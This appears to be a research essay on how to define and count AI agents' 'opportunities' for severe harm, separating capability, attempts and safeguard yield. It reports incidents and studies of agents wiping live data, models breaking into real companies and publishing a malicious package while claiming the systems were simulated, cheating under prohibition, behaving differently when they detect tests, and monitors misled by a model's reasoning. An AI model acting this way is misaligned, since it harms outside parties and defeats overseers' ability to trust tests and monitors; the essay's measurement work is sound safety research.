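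A stricter test would also require that the particular model be able to cause the harm. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They require reliability because a program that prints random text could print anything by luck, and hardly anyone would say that it is able to. If the test uses this definition, an opportunity exists only if the model would reliably cause the harm if it tried. But this would exclude some dangerous models. A model that succeeds in one break-in out of twenty is still dangerous if it makes a thousand attempts. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting how reliable a model must be depend on the capability, and they note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be a concern.

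Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, separate three kinds of capability according to how much of the surroundings they take as given:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any resources at all. A chatbot saved on a disk that nobody has loaded is still absolutely capable of chatting.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the resources it has. A system without an internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web.
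- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with resources that it could obtain from where it is. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers can reach that capability if it can browse to an online calculator.

Reachable capability is the closest of these to the existence test because it includes things the agent could acquire as it works, such as a key in a file it has not yet opened. However, it depends on the model as well as its surroundings, so better training can extend what is reachable even if the machine stays the same.

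### A count that changes with every release

The choice between the two definitions affects how one interprets a rise in harm. Suppose an operator has 100,000 episodes a year, and 1,000 of them contain a route to wiping live data. In 200 of these, the route is a single ordinary command. In the other 800, it takes difficult hacking that the current model can't do. The operator switches to a new model that can manage half of the difficult routes. Each model uses a route in 1% of the episodes where it can, and nothing else changes.

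| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions per year | 2 | 6 |
| Opportunities, model-independent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Propensity, model-independent | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Opportunities, model-relative | 200 | 600 |
| Propensity, model-relative | 1% | 1% |

Either definition could lead someone to fix the wrong thing. The model-independent definition makes the new model look three times as prone to severe actions, although it is no more likely than the old one to use a route it can manage. Under the model-relative definition, opportunities have tripled, even though the operator's machines have not changed.

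*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) identifies the same problem in tests of AI propensities, which often confuse propensity with capability when situations vary in difficulty. It separates properties of the system from properties of the situation, and points out that language models can now rate the difficulty of each situation cheaply against a written scale. For opportunities, this suggests giving skill a term of its own:

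P(harm) = P(O) × P(able | O) × P(harm | O and able) + the remaining harm

Here O is the model-independent opportunity, and "able" means that the model could cause the harm if it tried. The old model's probability is 1% × 20% × 1%, or 2 in 100,000, and the new model's is 1% × 60% × 1%, or 6 in 100,000. Now only the skill term changes, from 20% to 60%. Harm that an agent causes by a fluke and could not repeat goes into the remainder.

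It is hard to test whether a model could have caused harm, because a model that refuses to try looks the same as one that can't. Wang and colleagues ran an inexpensive model with instructions to be reckless, and it failed to cause harm in 44 of the 51 rebuilds where the five main models had also caused none. They warn that this doesn't prove the harm was out of reach, because even a reckless model stops when the task gives it no reason to continue. When they later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 rebuilds, so those runs can't be used to judge the model's skill.

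For many accidents, the agent's skill hardly matters. Running a test suite takes almost no skill, so nearly every agent can do the damage, and the two definitions give the same count. Less capable models may even be more dangerous here, as the mistaken transfer suggests. Skill makes a large difference mainly for harms like break-ins, where the agent has to overcome an obstacle.

The model-relative count helps a security team decide what to fix this week. In the example, the old model poses no threat through 800 of the 1,000 routes, so a team that works through all 1,000 in random order will waste most of its time. But the team can get the same benefit by rating each route for difficulty and starting with the easy ones, while keeping the rest on the list.

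A count of opportunities that doesn't depend on the model also makes it possible to compare successive models. On the 63 rebuilds that Wang and colleagues could run with Claude Sonnet 5.5, that model caused harm in 12% of runs with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. These rates are comparable because all six models faced the same hazards. If each model had its own list of opportunities, the rates would have different denominators, and a model could look safer just because its list was longer.

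For these reasons, it seems best to define opportunity without reference to the model's skill, within the limits on information, steps and undiscovered flaws described above. This definition includes opportunities that no current model could use. Some of them will become usable without anyone noticing, because a key that an operator forgets today may still be there when a more capable model is installed. In the example, all 400 routes that became usable with the new model were already on the operator's machines the year before.

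## Does an opportunity count if a safeguard would block the attempt?

Railway's system did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion at PocketOS. If it had, and a person had refused, the agent would still have found the key and sent the command, but the live data would have survived. Under the definition based on effect, the agent would therefore have had no opportunity. But an analyst who left the case out would lose important evidence about the agent.

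Published work differs on whether an agent has an opportunity if a safeguard would block its attempt. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed, given safeguards). Under these definitions, an agent has no opportunity if a safeguard would always stop it, though it may still have the means. METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

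Other researchers count the chance to try as an opportunity. *RecreationWorld* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent has to work out how a program behaves by using it. It records each attempt to take a shortcut, such as opening protected files, even if the attempt fails or a control blocks it. The count is not meant to show that an agent succeeded or had bad intentions. Ying and colleagues agree with METR on this point, since their definition of loss of control excludes blocked actions.

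### Attempts and effects

Bouke keeps the two ideas apart by giving each its own number. For a single step of an episode,

e = a × b

The attempt probability, a, is the chance that the agent tries an out-of-scope action at a given step. An action is out of scope if it targets something the operator has not approved, whatever the agent's intention. The boundary yield, b, is the chance that such an attempt takes effect instead of being blocked. Their product, e, is the chance that an out-of-scope action takes effect at that step, so the risk over a whole episode also depends on the number of steps.

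A blocked attempt does not end the episode in Bouke's model, and the agent may try again. One blocked attempt also does not show that b is zero. If a log records both blocked and successful attempts, an analyst can estimate a from the share of steps with an attempt, and b from the share of attempts that took effect. If the log records only successful attempts, the analyst can estimate only e.

Two systems with the same e can need very different repairs. In this invented example, every out-of-scope action that takes effect does severe harm:

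| | Reckless agent, strong safeguards | Careful agent, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt probability, a | 10% | 0.1% |
| Boundary yield, b | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of harm per step, e | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts in a million steps | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that take effect | 100 | 100 |
| Harms if every safeguard failed | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Halving a lowers e as much as halving b does, as Bouke points out, but one is usually easier than the other. The reckless agent tries something out of scope at one step in ten, and its safeguards already stop 999 attempts in 1,000. Better safeguards would gain little, so the obvious thing to fix is the agent's behavior. Its developer could retrain it, or the operator could choose a different model. The careful agent rarely tries anything out of scope, but one attempt in ten gets through, so its operator should look for loose permissions,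 exposed credentials and gaps in the machine's isolation.

The operators also face different risks if their safeguards fail or change. If the safeguards failed for a day, the reckless agent would do 100 times as much damage as the careful one. Moving the reckless agent to the weaker safeguards would raise its chance of harm to 10% × 10%, or 1 step in 100, if it kept trying as often as before.

### Why the product is exact only for the same history

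The equation is the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The equation holds exactly when a and b describe the same situation, including everything that has already happened in the episode, so Bouke defines both for a given history.

Multiplying averages taken over different situations can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent takes half its steps on locked-down machines, where the chance of an attempt (a) is 2% and the chance that an attempt takes effect (b) is 10%. It takes the other half on loosely secured machines, where a is 20% and b is 90%. The chance of harm per step is 0.2% on the first kind and 18% on the second, which averages to 9.1%. Multiplying the average a (11%) by the average b (50%) gives only 5.5%. The analyst can recover 9.1% by multiplying the average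 a by the share of all attempts that took effect, a yield of 83%. But that yield doesn't describe either kind of machine, so using it to forecast harm on one of them would be misleading.

Even for a single history, a depends partly on the environment and b partly on the agent. The agent's next attempt depends partly on how the safeguard responded to its last one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested software that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules before letting it run. Five small and medium-sized Qwen models worked through customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. When the software reported only that it had not carried out an action, it blocked 983 calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, it blocked 719, or 27% fewer. No forbidden action took effect in either version, so b was zero in both. The models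 and rules were also the same in both, so the agents made fewer forbidden attempts because the refusals were more helpful.

The yield depends in turn on what the agent chooses to try and how skilfully. A permission check may stop a crude attempt and miss a clever one, so a more capable model may have a higher b against the same check. *ScopeBench* (2026), which gives agents 30 hacking-style tasks with and without stated limits, found that a model's skill did not track how well it stayed within the limits. Models ranged from 12% to 81% in raw capability, and from 13% to 66% in how often they broke the limits. A model's record of attempts therefore cannot be used to guess how often its attempts would succeed, or the reverse.

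### Runs in which agents tried and sometimes succeeded

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) appear to measure both factors in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to move money in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. They ran each request in three versions: without tools, with tools and a block on prohibited transfers, and with tools but no block. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs with the block, and prohibited transfers took effect in 41% of runs without it.

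Dividing 41 by 82 does not give the share of attempts that got through, because the two figures come from separate versions of the experiment and the design fixed the yield in each. One version had a block meant to stop every prohibited transfer, and the other was meant to let every one through. Bouke comes close to concluding that half of the attempts got through by describing the two figures as a and a × b measured in the same runs.

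The gap between 82% and 41% may not reflect a difference in the model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues report 50 runs for each kind of request in each version, but 41% of 50 is not a whole number. They also give 82% as the combined rate of attempted and completed violations for these requests, although the average of 82% and 41% is about 62%. It would explain both discrepancies if the model attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs in each version, with and without the block. That would make 82 attempts in 100 runs, of which the 41 in the version without the block took effect.

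The paper's comparison of 85% with tools against 0% in text only also needs care. The 85% is Llama 3.1's rate on ambiguously worded requests, the highest for either model on any kind of request. Its rate on emergency requests was 12%. The 0% was inevitable, because a model without tools cannot transfer money. The content of the text replies is more informative. In them, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the limit, even on the kinds of request where it usually tried to break it with tools, so its chat answers were a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent.

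Ivanov (2025), in *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, did record attempts and successes in the same runs. Seven models of that year each took a quiz 25 times. The questions had no legitimate answer, and the models knew that they were under surveillance, confined to a sandbox and forbidden to cheat. Two OpenAI models show why it helps to have both numbers:

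| | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 23 of 25 (92%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Attempts that succeeded | 3 of 23 (13%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Runs with successful cheating | 3 of 25 (12%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

o4-mini tried to cheat almost six times as often as the other model, though their success counts, 3 and 2 out of 25, are too close to tell apart. Both faced the same safeguards, so anyone choosing between them would want to know about the difference in attempts, especially if the safeguards in the new setting might be weaker.

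The share of attempts that succeeded is harder to interpret. Some attempts failed because the model voluntarily gave up after nearly succeeding, so the 3 in 23 success rate does not reflect the safeguards alone. The 2 in 4 is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 85%. Cheating on a quiz is far from a severe action, and Ivanov acknowledges that the set-up looked like a test, which may have changed how the models behaved.

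### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

In Bouke's audit, the environment let an out-of-scope action take effect in 20 of 22 incidents, and the other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox. This cannot show that safeguards rarely work, because people usually write an incident report after something has gone wrong. If agents made 10,000 attempts and safeguards stopped 99% of them, there would be 100 effects to report and 9,900 blocked attempts that probably nobody would publish. The action would have taken effect in every published case. Bouke does not estimate b from the incidents, since the reports don't record how many attempts came before the successful one or how many failed. The reports are more useful for finding out what to repair. In 19 of the 22 incidents, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open connection to the internet.

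Testers can log every attempt, so evaluations could supply the missing numbers, but few do. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, 11 fully separate blocked attempts from successful ones and 12 do so in part. The remaining 79 either don't make the distinction or don't mention it.

Without that distinction, even a perfect score is ambiguous. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 office tasks with a target that was impossible to reach within the rules. In 840 runs, the agents never used a forbidden tool to reach it. Bouke interprets this to mean that the software would have blocked the tool, so b was zero and the result doesn't show how often the agents tried. But Xu and Wu describe the tool as one that would have worked, and report 30 runs in which a message told the agent, while it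 could still use the tool, that doing so would count towards the target. On their account, b was above zero and the agents declined a real chance. The 840 runs are therefore quite good evidence that the agents' propensity is low if the tool worked, and no evidence about it otherwise.

### The case for each definition

Counting only the opportunities where an attempt would succeed is useful for forecasting harm. If a safeguard would certainly stop the action, the episode cannot add to the total harm, and leaving it out helps limit the denominator to episodes that could. Under this definition, an operator also gets credit for installing a safeguard, because the number of opportunities falls.

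Counting blocked attempts can greatly exaggerate the danger. Without a guard, the agents that Sankar and colleagues tested carried out at least 33 forbidden actions. With one, the guard blocked 983 or 719 calls, depending on the kind of refusal. So most of the blocks did not prevent a violation. Many of the blocked calls were malformed or aimed at a tool the agent didn't have, and would probably have failed anyway. Others were repeats, since agents often try again after a refusal.

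Many blocked actions are also ordinary work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents under security restrictions like those of a large company, without telling them what the restrictions were. Under the strictest policy, 675 of 2,051 runs hit at least one block. Runs that hit the network restriction did so 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for runs that hit the limits on administrator rights. An agent that retries a failed software download nine times is probably not dangerous, so counting each block would overstate the danger. The severity threshold removes most of these cases, because the blocked actions would have done no serious harm if they had succeeded.

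The argument for counting blocked opportunities is that they provide most of the evidence about the agent. Suppose an operator has records of 10,000 episodes in which an agent held a key that could delete live data. In 9,900 of them, a confirmation step would have blocked any deletion, but in the other 100 a configuration error had switched that step off. The agent tried to delete the data in 2% of episodes in each group.

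| | Only chances that would succeed | All chances to try |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 100 | 10,000 |
| Attempts | 2 | 200 |
| Attempts that took effect | 2 | 2 |
| Attempt rate, with 95% interval | 2% (0.6% to 7%) | 2% (1.7% to 2.3%) |
| Forecast of harms per 10,000 episodes if the step fails everywhere | 200 (about 55 to 700) | 200 (about 170 to 230) |

Both definitions account for the 2 past harms. But an analyst who counts only the chances that would succeed has to estimate the agent's behaviour from 2 events, while one who also counts blocked chances has 200. The larger sample helps only if the agent behaves the same way whether the safeguard is on or off. It might not, since an agent that expects a person to check its work may be willing to try more. The experiment with refusals showed that agents do respond to the messages they get from a safeguard.

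"A chance to try" also needs a limit, because any agent with a shell and an internet connection can send a delete command to a stranger's server, even if the server rejects it. A workable limit is to name the safeguards being considered and count an opportunity only if the agent could cause the harm with those safeguards switched off. The stray key behind a confirmation step still counts under this rule, but the stranger's server doesn't, because the agent has no credential for it.

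With O defined in this way, the rate of harm splits into three parts:

P(harm) = P(O) × P(attempt | O) × P(effect | O and attempt) + the remaining harm

The last factor in the product corresponds to b over a whole episode, and includes both the agent's skill and the strength of the safeguards. Keeping only the cases that would still succeed with the safeguards on recovers METR's sense of opportunity, so keeping the evidence doesn't require giving up the forecast. This version can't be recovered from METR's, because a record based on METR's sense leaves out the blocked chances.

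An analyst can check both conditions with the reckless script from the rebuilt incidents. If the script causes the harm in a copy of the environment with the named safeguards off, the opportunity exists. A second run with the safeguards on shows whether they stop that route. The analyst has to publish the list of safeguards with the count, because the line between a safeguard and missing access is partly a matter of choice. A read-only database account, for example, rejects a deletion as a confirmation step can. Every episode that uses the account counts as an opportunity if the analyst treats it as a safeguard, but none does if the analyst treats it as missing access.

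## Must the agent notice the opportunity and believe it is real?

The PocketOS agent could have deleted the live database as soon as it started work, but it learned of the key only when it opened the unrelated file. It then deleted the storage, apparently without knowing what it held. One analyst might date the opportunity from the start of the episode, and another from when the agent opened the file. A third might say the agent never had an opportunity to destroy live data, because it didn't know the data was live.

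These analysts disagree because they conflate three things. An opportunity *exists* if the environment makes a severe action possible, whatever the agent knows. The agent has *seen* the opportunity if the facts that reveal it appeared in something the agent read, such as a file or a tool's output. The agent *believes* in the opportunity if it thinks those facts are true and, in particular, that the system it could damage is real. A complete log shows what the agent has seen, but an analyst has to infer what the agent believes from what it writes and from whether its behaviour changes when the evidence changes.

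An opportunity can exist without the agent noticing it or believing it is real, and an agent can believe in one that does not exist. A working key may be in a file that no agent ever opens. An agent may reach a real company's server and think it is part of a simulation, or mistake a staged chance for a real one. All the data in the rebuilds by Wang and colleagues is synthetic, so wiping the "live" records harms nobody. But an agent that does not suspect a test has every reason to think the records belong to customers. Under the definition based on effect, a staged chance is not an opportunity for a severe action, but it can be used to estimate how the agent would behave if it had one.

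### Seeing the means and seeing the danger

An agent can do severe harm without deciding to, so opportunities it hasn't seen can count too. It does have to know about a key before it can decide to use it. The invented figures below compare a stray key with a test suite connected to a live database. "Seen" means that the agent read the file containing the key, or the setting that shows which database the tests use.

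| | Stray key | Tests on the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the opportunity exists | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes in which the agent has seen it | 100 | 400 |
| Severe actions after seeing it | 2 | 8 |
| Severe actions without seeing it | 0 | 300 |
| Propensity, counting every existing opportunity | 0.2% | 30.8% |
| Propensity, counting only seen opportunities | 2% | 2% |

If only seen opportunities count, the two hazards look equally dangerous, and 300 of the 308 database wipes fall outside the definition. The full calculation has to include both groups:

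P(harm | O) = P(seen | O) × P(harm | O and seen) + P(unseen | O) × P(harm | O and unseen)

For the tests, this gives 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.308. For the key, the second product is zero, because an agent that doesn't know about the key won't use it. An agent is more likely to do harm if it sees the means to do so, and usually less likely if it sees that an ordinary action is dangerous. The agent at PocketOS had seen the means but apparently didn't realize that its action was dangerous.

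### When an agent has to discover its options

Jaipersaud and Creager varied how much a model had to find out for itself. They placed 94 conflicts between an assigned goal and a harmful act in a simulated mailbox, and ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 1,880 times in each of three versions. The goal, messages and tools were the same throughout. When the relevant messages were already open and the prompt said that only the harmful act would preserve the goal, the model carried out the act in 45.3% of runs. When the messages were open but the model had to work out what to do, the rate was 25.4%. When it also had to find the messages, the rate was 2.8%. The harmful act was available in all three versions, so under a definition that counts opportunities whether or not the model notices them, the model had the same number of opportunities in each version but very different propensities to act on them.

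Their way of splitting the rate, into how often a run reaches a decision and how often that decision is harmful, helps to show what changed. In a simpler set-up, where one prompt contained all the facts and the model described its next action in a sentence, the split was

0.917 × 0.521 = 0.478

When the model had to make a tool call instead, it reached a decision in 86.9% of runs and chose harm in 84.9% of those decisions, so 73.8% of all runs were harmful. It reached a decision slightly less often than before, but chose harm far more often when it did. In the mailbox where the model had to find everything, only about 16% of runs reached a decision. Since 2.8% of all runs were harmful, about 18% of decisions must have been harmful, compared with at least 45% when everything was stated up front. The low rate in the hardest version therefore came from both fewer decisions and a smaller share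 of harmful ones.

The 84% includes any run in which the model read every message and passed the matter to a human, so it does not measure how often the model missed the opportunity. Finding out what the model had seen would require checking which messages it opened. The labels are also imperfect. A language model assigned them, and an author who checked 30 agreed with 25.

These results all come from one fairly small model. A more capable agent would probably find more of the messages, so its rate might fall less steeply. If the rate in such a test is low because the agent rarely finds the harmful option, the rate may rise as the agent gets better at searching, even if the agent is no more willing to do harm.

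### When an agent overlooks the danger

In the harms that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, agents more often missed a danger. A language model read the transcripts of 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read an output that showed the hazard, such as a listing in which the files it was about to rely on were empty placeholders. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 runs, though in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. An analyst who searches the logs for such evidence would say that the agent had seen the hazard in 64 runs, but nothing the agent wrote suggests that it understood the hazard in any of them.

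To test whether understanding would have helped, they added notes to the agents' tool outputs and reran the 7 to 11 rebuilds that each model had failed most often. In the Replit rebuild, for example, the full warning was that the tests drop the live database.

| Change | Runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83% to 98% |
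| Note stating the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| Full warning, stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| User's message repeats the rule against the action | 67% to 80% |

The neutral note made almost no difference, so the interruption alone does not explain the effect. With the note that gave only the fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of runs, and adding the consequence cut this to 1 run in 40. An agent can apparently be given the fact and still fail to connect it with what it is about to do. However, a warning after every output may also work as advice, because it implies that someone wants the agent to avoid the consequence. The comparison with the neutral note does not rule this out.

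Wang and colleagues also rewound 208 harmful runs to just before the first harmful step and had the model decide again, five times for each of several changes. In 53 runs, a warning at least halved the rate of harm, whether it came early or just before the step. They classify these as cases where the agent never saw the hazard. In another 42, no change halved the rate, not even a warning in the last output before the step, so they conclude that the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. Because the classification is based on how the model responds to a warning, "never saw" probably also covers agents that read the evidence but missed its meaning, which would respond in much the same way as agents that never read it.

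### Real companies taken for part of an exercise

Anthropic's four break-ins show what can happen when an agent misreads the evidence it sees. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

In July 2026, Anthropic explained the three incidents it then knew of mainly as an operational failure. It said the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise because they had been misinformed. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real target. In September, after studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that it should not have inferred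 so much about their beliefs from what they wrote.

The main evidence comes from a run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. During the run, the model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly described the evidence as real following only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise signs that the systems were real, but did not accept them while pursuing its task.

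The model's stated belief also changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on the plan to publish the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. Under a definition based on belief, an opportunity would have existed early in the run and disappeared before the harm occurred, even though the internet connection did not change.

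To test whether belief mattered, Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. The three models it studied in depth responded to different things:

- For Claude Mythos 5, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said so, or at least said that it might be, from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, as before. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.
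- The internal research model had stopped in the original run after recognising a real company. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when the company's name was fictitious, and always did so when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued in all four of its runs. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, with the model acting against the target in 69% of replays without it and 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

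Opus 4.7 seems to have been mistaken about whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised this, it conceded every time that nobody had. So whether an agent believes an opportunity is "real" involves at least two questions: whether it believes the system exists outside the test, and whether it believes the system's owner has agreed to the exercise.

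Replays are limited evidence because each starts from a transcript in which the model has already done a lot of questionable work, so the model may partly have been continuing what it was already doing. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Among recent misalignment incidents, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's Gemini has also hacked three companies. The break-ins show that the opportunities existed, but not whether Gemini believed the companies were real. An analyst could therefore count them as opportunities that existed, but not as opportunities that Gemini believed were real.

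### Saying that an attack would do harm, and attacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test.

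In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

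The replays were staged, so nobody was at risk, but the model answered as if the danger were real. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked under conditions in which, when asked separately, they said that this would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5. For that model at least, what it said about the danger was a poor guide to what it would do, so an analyst should not assume that an agent that acts harmfully must have misunderstood its situation.

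### What suspicion of a test does to the evidence

A staged opportunity is useful evidence only if the agent behaves as it would in a real one. This has become harder to assume. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor.

There is evidence that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour, though it does not necessarily do so. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a test that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.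 Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Other tests suggest the opposite effect. When Anthropic recreated the break-ins in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, and Anthropic thinks this belief makes harmful actions more likely. The two findings are compatible, because an agent has a reason to behave well if it thinks its conduct is being checked, but may see no reason to hold back if it thinks its victims are imaginary. The rate of severe actions in a staged test can therefore be lower or higher than the real rate, depending on which of these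 the agent believes.

Recognising tests can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. If a tester stages 500 opportunities and the agent never takes one, the formula given earlier for a run of zeros gives an upper limit of about 0.8% on its propensity. But if the agent recognised the test in 400 of those runs, the remaining 100 alone give an upper limit of about 3.7%. The tester can use the other 400 only by assuming that recognising the test did not change the agent's behaviour.

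It is also hard to identify the 100. In the tests that IAPS cites, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Using tools that look inside the model, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure does not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A more direct check is to run the same test with and without cues that it is a test, as peralice did, and report both rates.

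Harmful behaviour in a staged test deserves more weight than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models have said the same while acting on real systems. Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation for most of a run that reached 15 outside machines. Restraint is weaker evidence when the model believes it may be in a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this belief partly explains why a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in their replays.

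Suspicion of being tested probably matters less for accidents. A suspicious agent may take more care in general, but it can't deliberately avoid a hazard it hasn't recognised. Staged tests of ordinary mistakes, such as the Replit rebuild, may therefore predict real behaviour better than tests of deliberate wrongdoing.

### Which questions depend on belief

To count opportunities, forecast harm or compare models, analysts need an objective definition, under which an opportunity exists whether or not the agent notices it or believes it is real. The owners of the 15 machines were exposed regardless of what Mythos 5 believed. If the definition depended on belief, the agent's mistakes would also change the count. Anthropic found that one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.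 When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. An analyst who labels opportunities by what an agent says about its situation could be misled in the same way.

Belief matters for explaining why an agent took an opportunity and for deciding whether a test result will carry over to real use, and it is needed to judge whether the agent did harm knowingly. For these questions, an analyst can keep the objective count and also record, for each opportunity, when the revealing facts first appeared in something the agent read and what the agent said about them, if anything. These two records should stay separate, since Opus 4.7 changed its answer about authorisation as soon as Anthropic asked a follow-up question.

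These records also help an operator choose a fix. In the invented example of tests connected to a live database, 300 of the wipes came from agents that had never read the setting, and a warning in the test command's output might prevent many of those wipes. The other 8 came from agents that had read it. Some of those agents may not have understood it, and a warning that states the consequence could still help them. If they understood it and ran the tests anyway, the operator needs a different model or a separate test database.

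## Does an opportunity require a motive?

A *motive* here is a reason for the agent to take the severe action instead of a safer one. An agent that runs its tests knowing they will wipe the live data presumably has a motive. It may be unable to finish its task otherwise, or it may expect a grader to look only at the result. In most episodes, most agents that could do severe harm have no motive, so one might count an opportunity only when the agent has one.

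### The case for counting only agents with a reason

Access is so common that counting every instance of it as an opportunity can distort an estimate. Every coding agent with a live key on its machine has access, but nearly all of them are doing routine work that the key would not help with. As in the earlier example of shell access, an average over all of these agents is a poor guide to the few that have a use for the key.

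The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests how large the difference can be. OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which agents exploit software vulnerabilities, and some of them began to trade help on an improvised message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke turns these figures into a ratio. Suppose agents discussed 100 tasks in all. Then they discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the other 700 (1%):

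(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

The ratio does not depend on the total number of tasks discussed, because that number cancels out. Agents on both kinds of task worked in the same kind of sandbox, so they would have the same opportunities under a definition based on access alone.

However, the ratio of 47 counts tasks rather than agents or attempts, so it doesn't compare propensities, and asking for help is not a severe action. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the board, so part of the ratio may reflect extra time to find the board. Still, Redwood Research, a safety research group that investigated the incident with METR, found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

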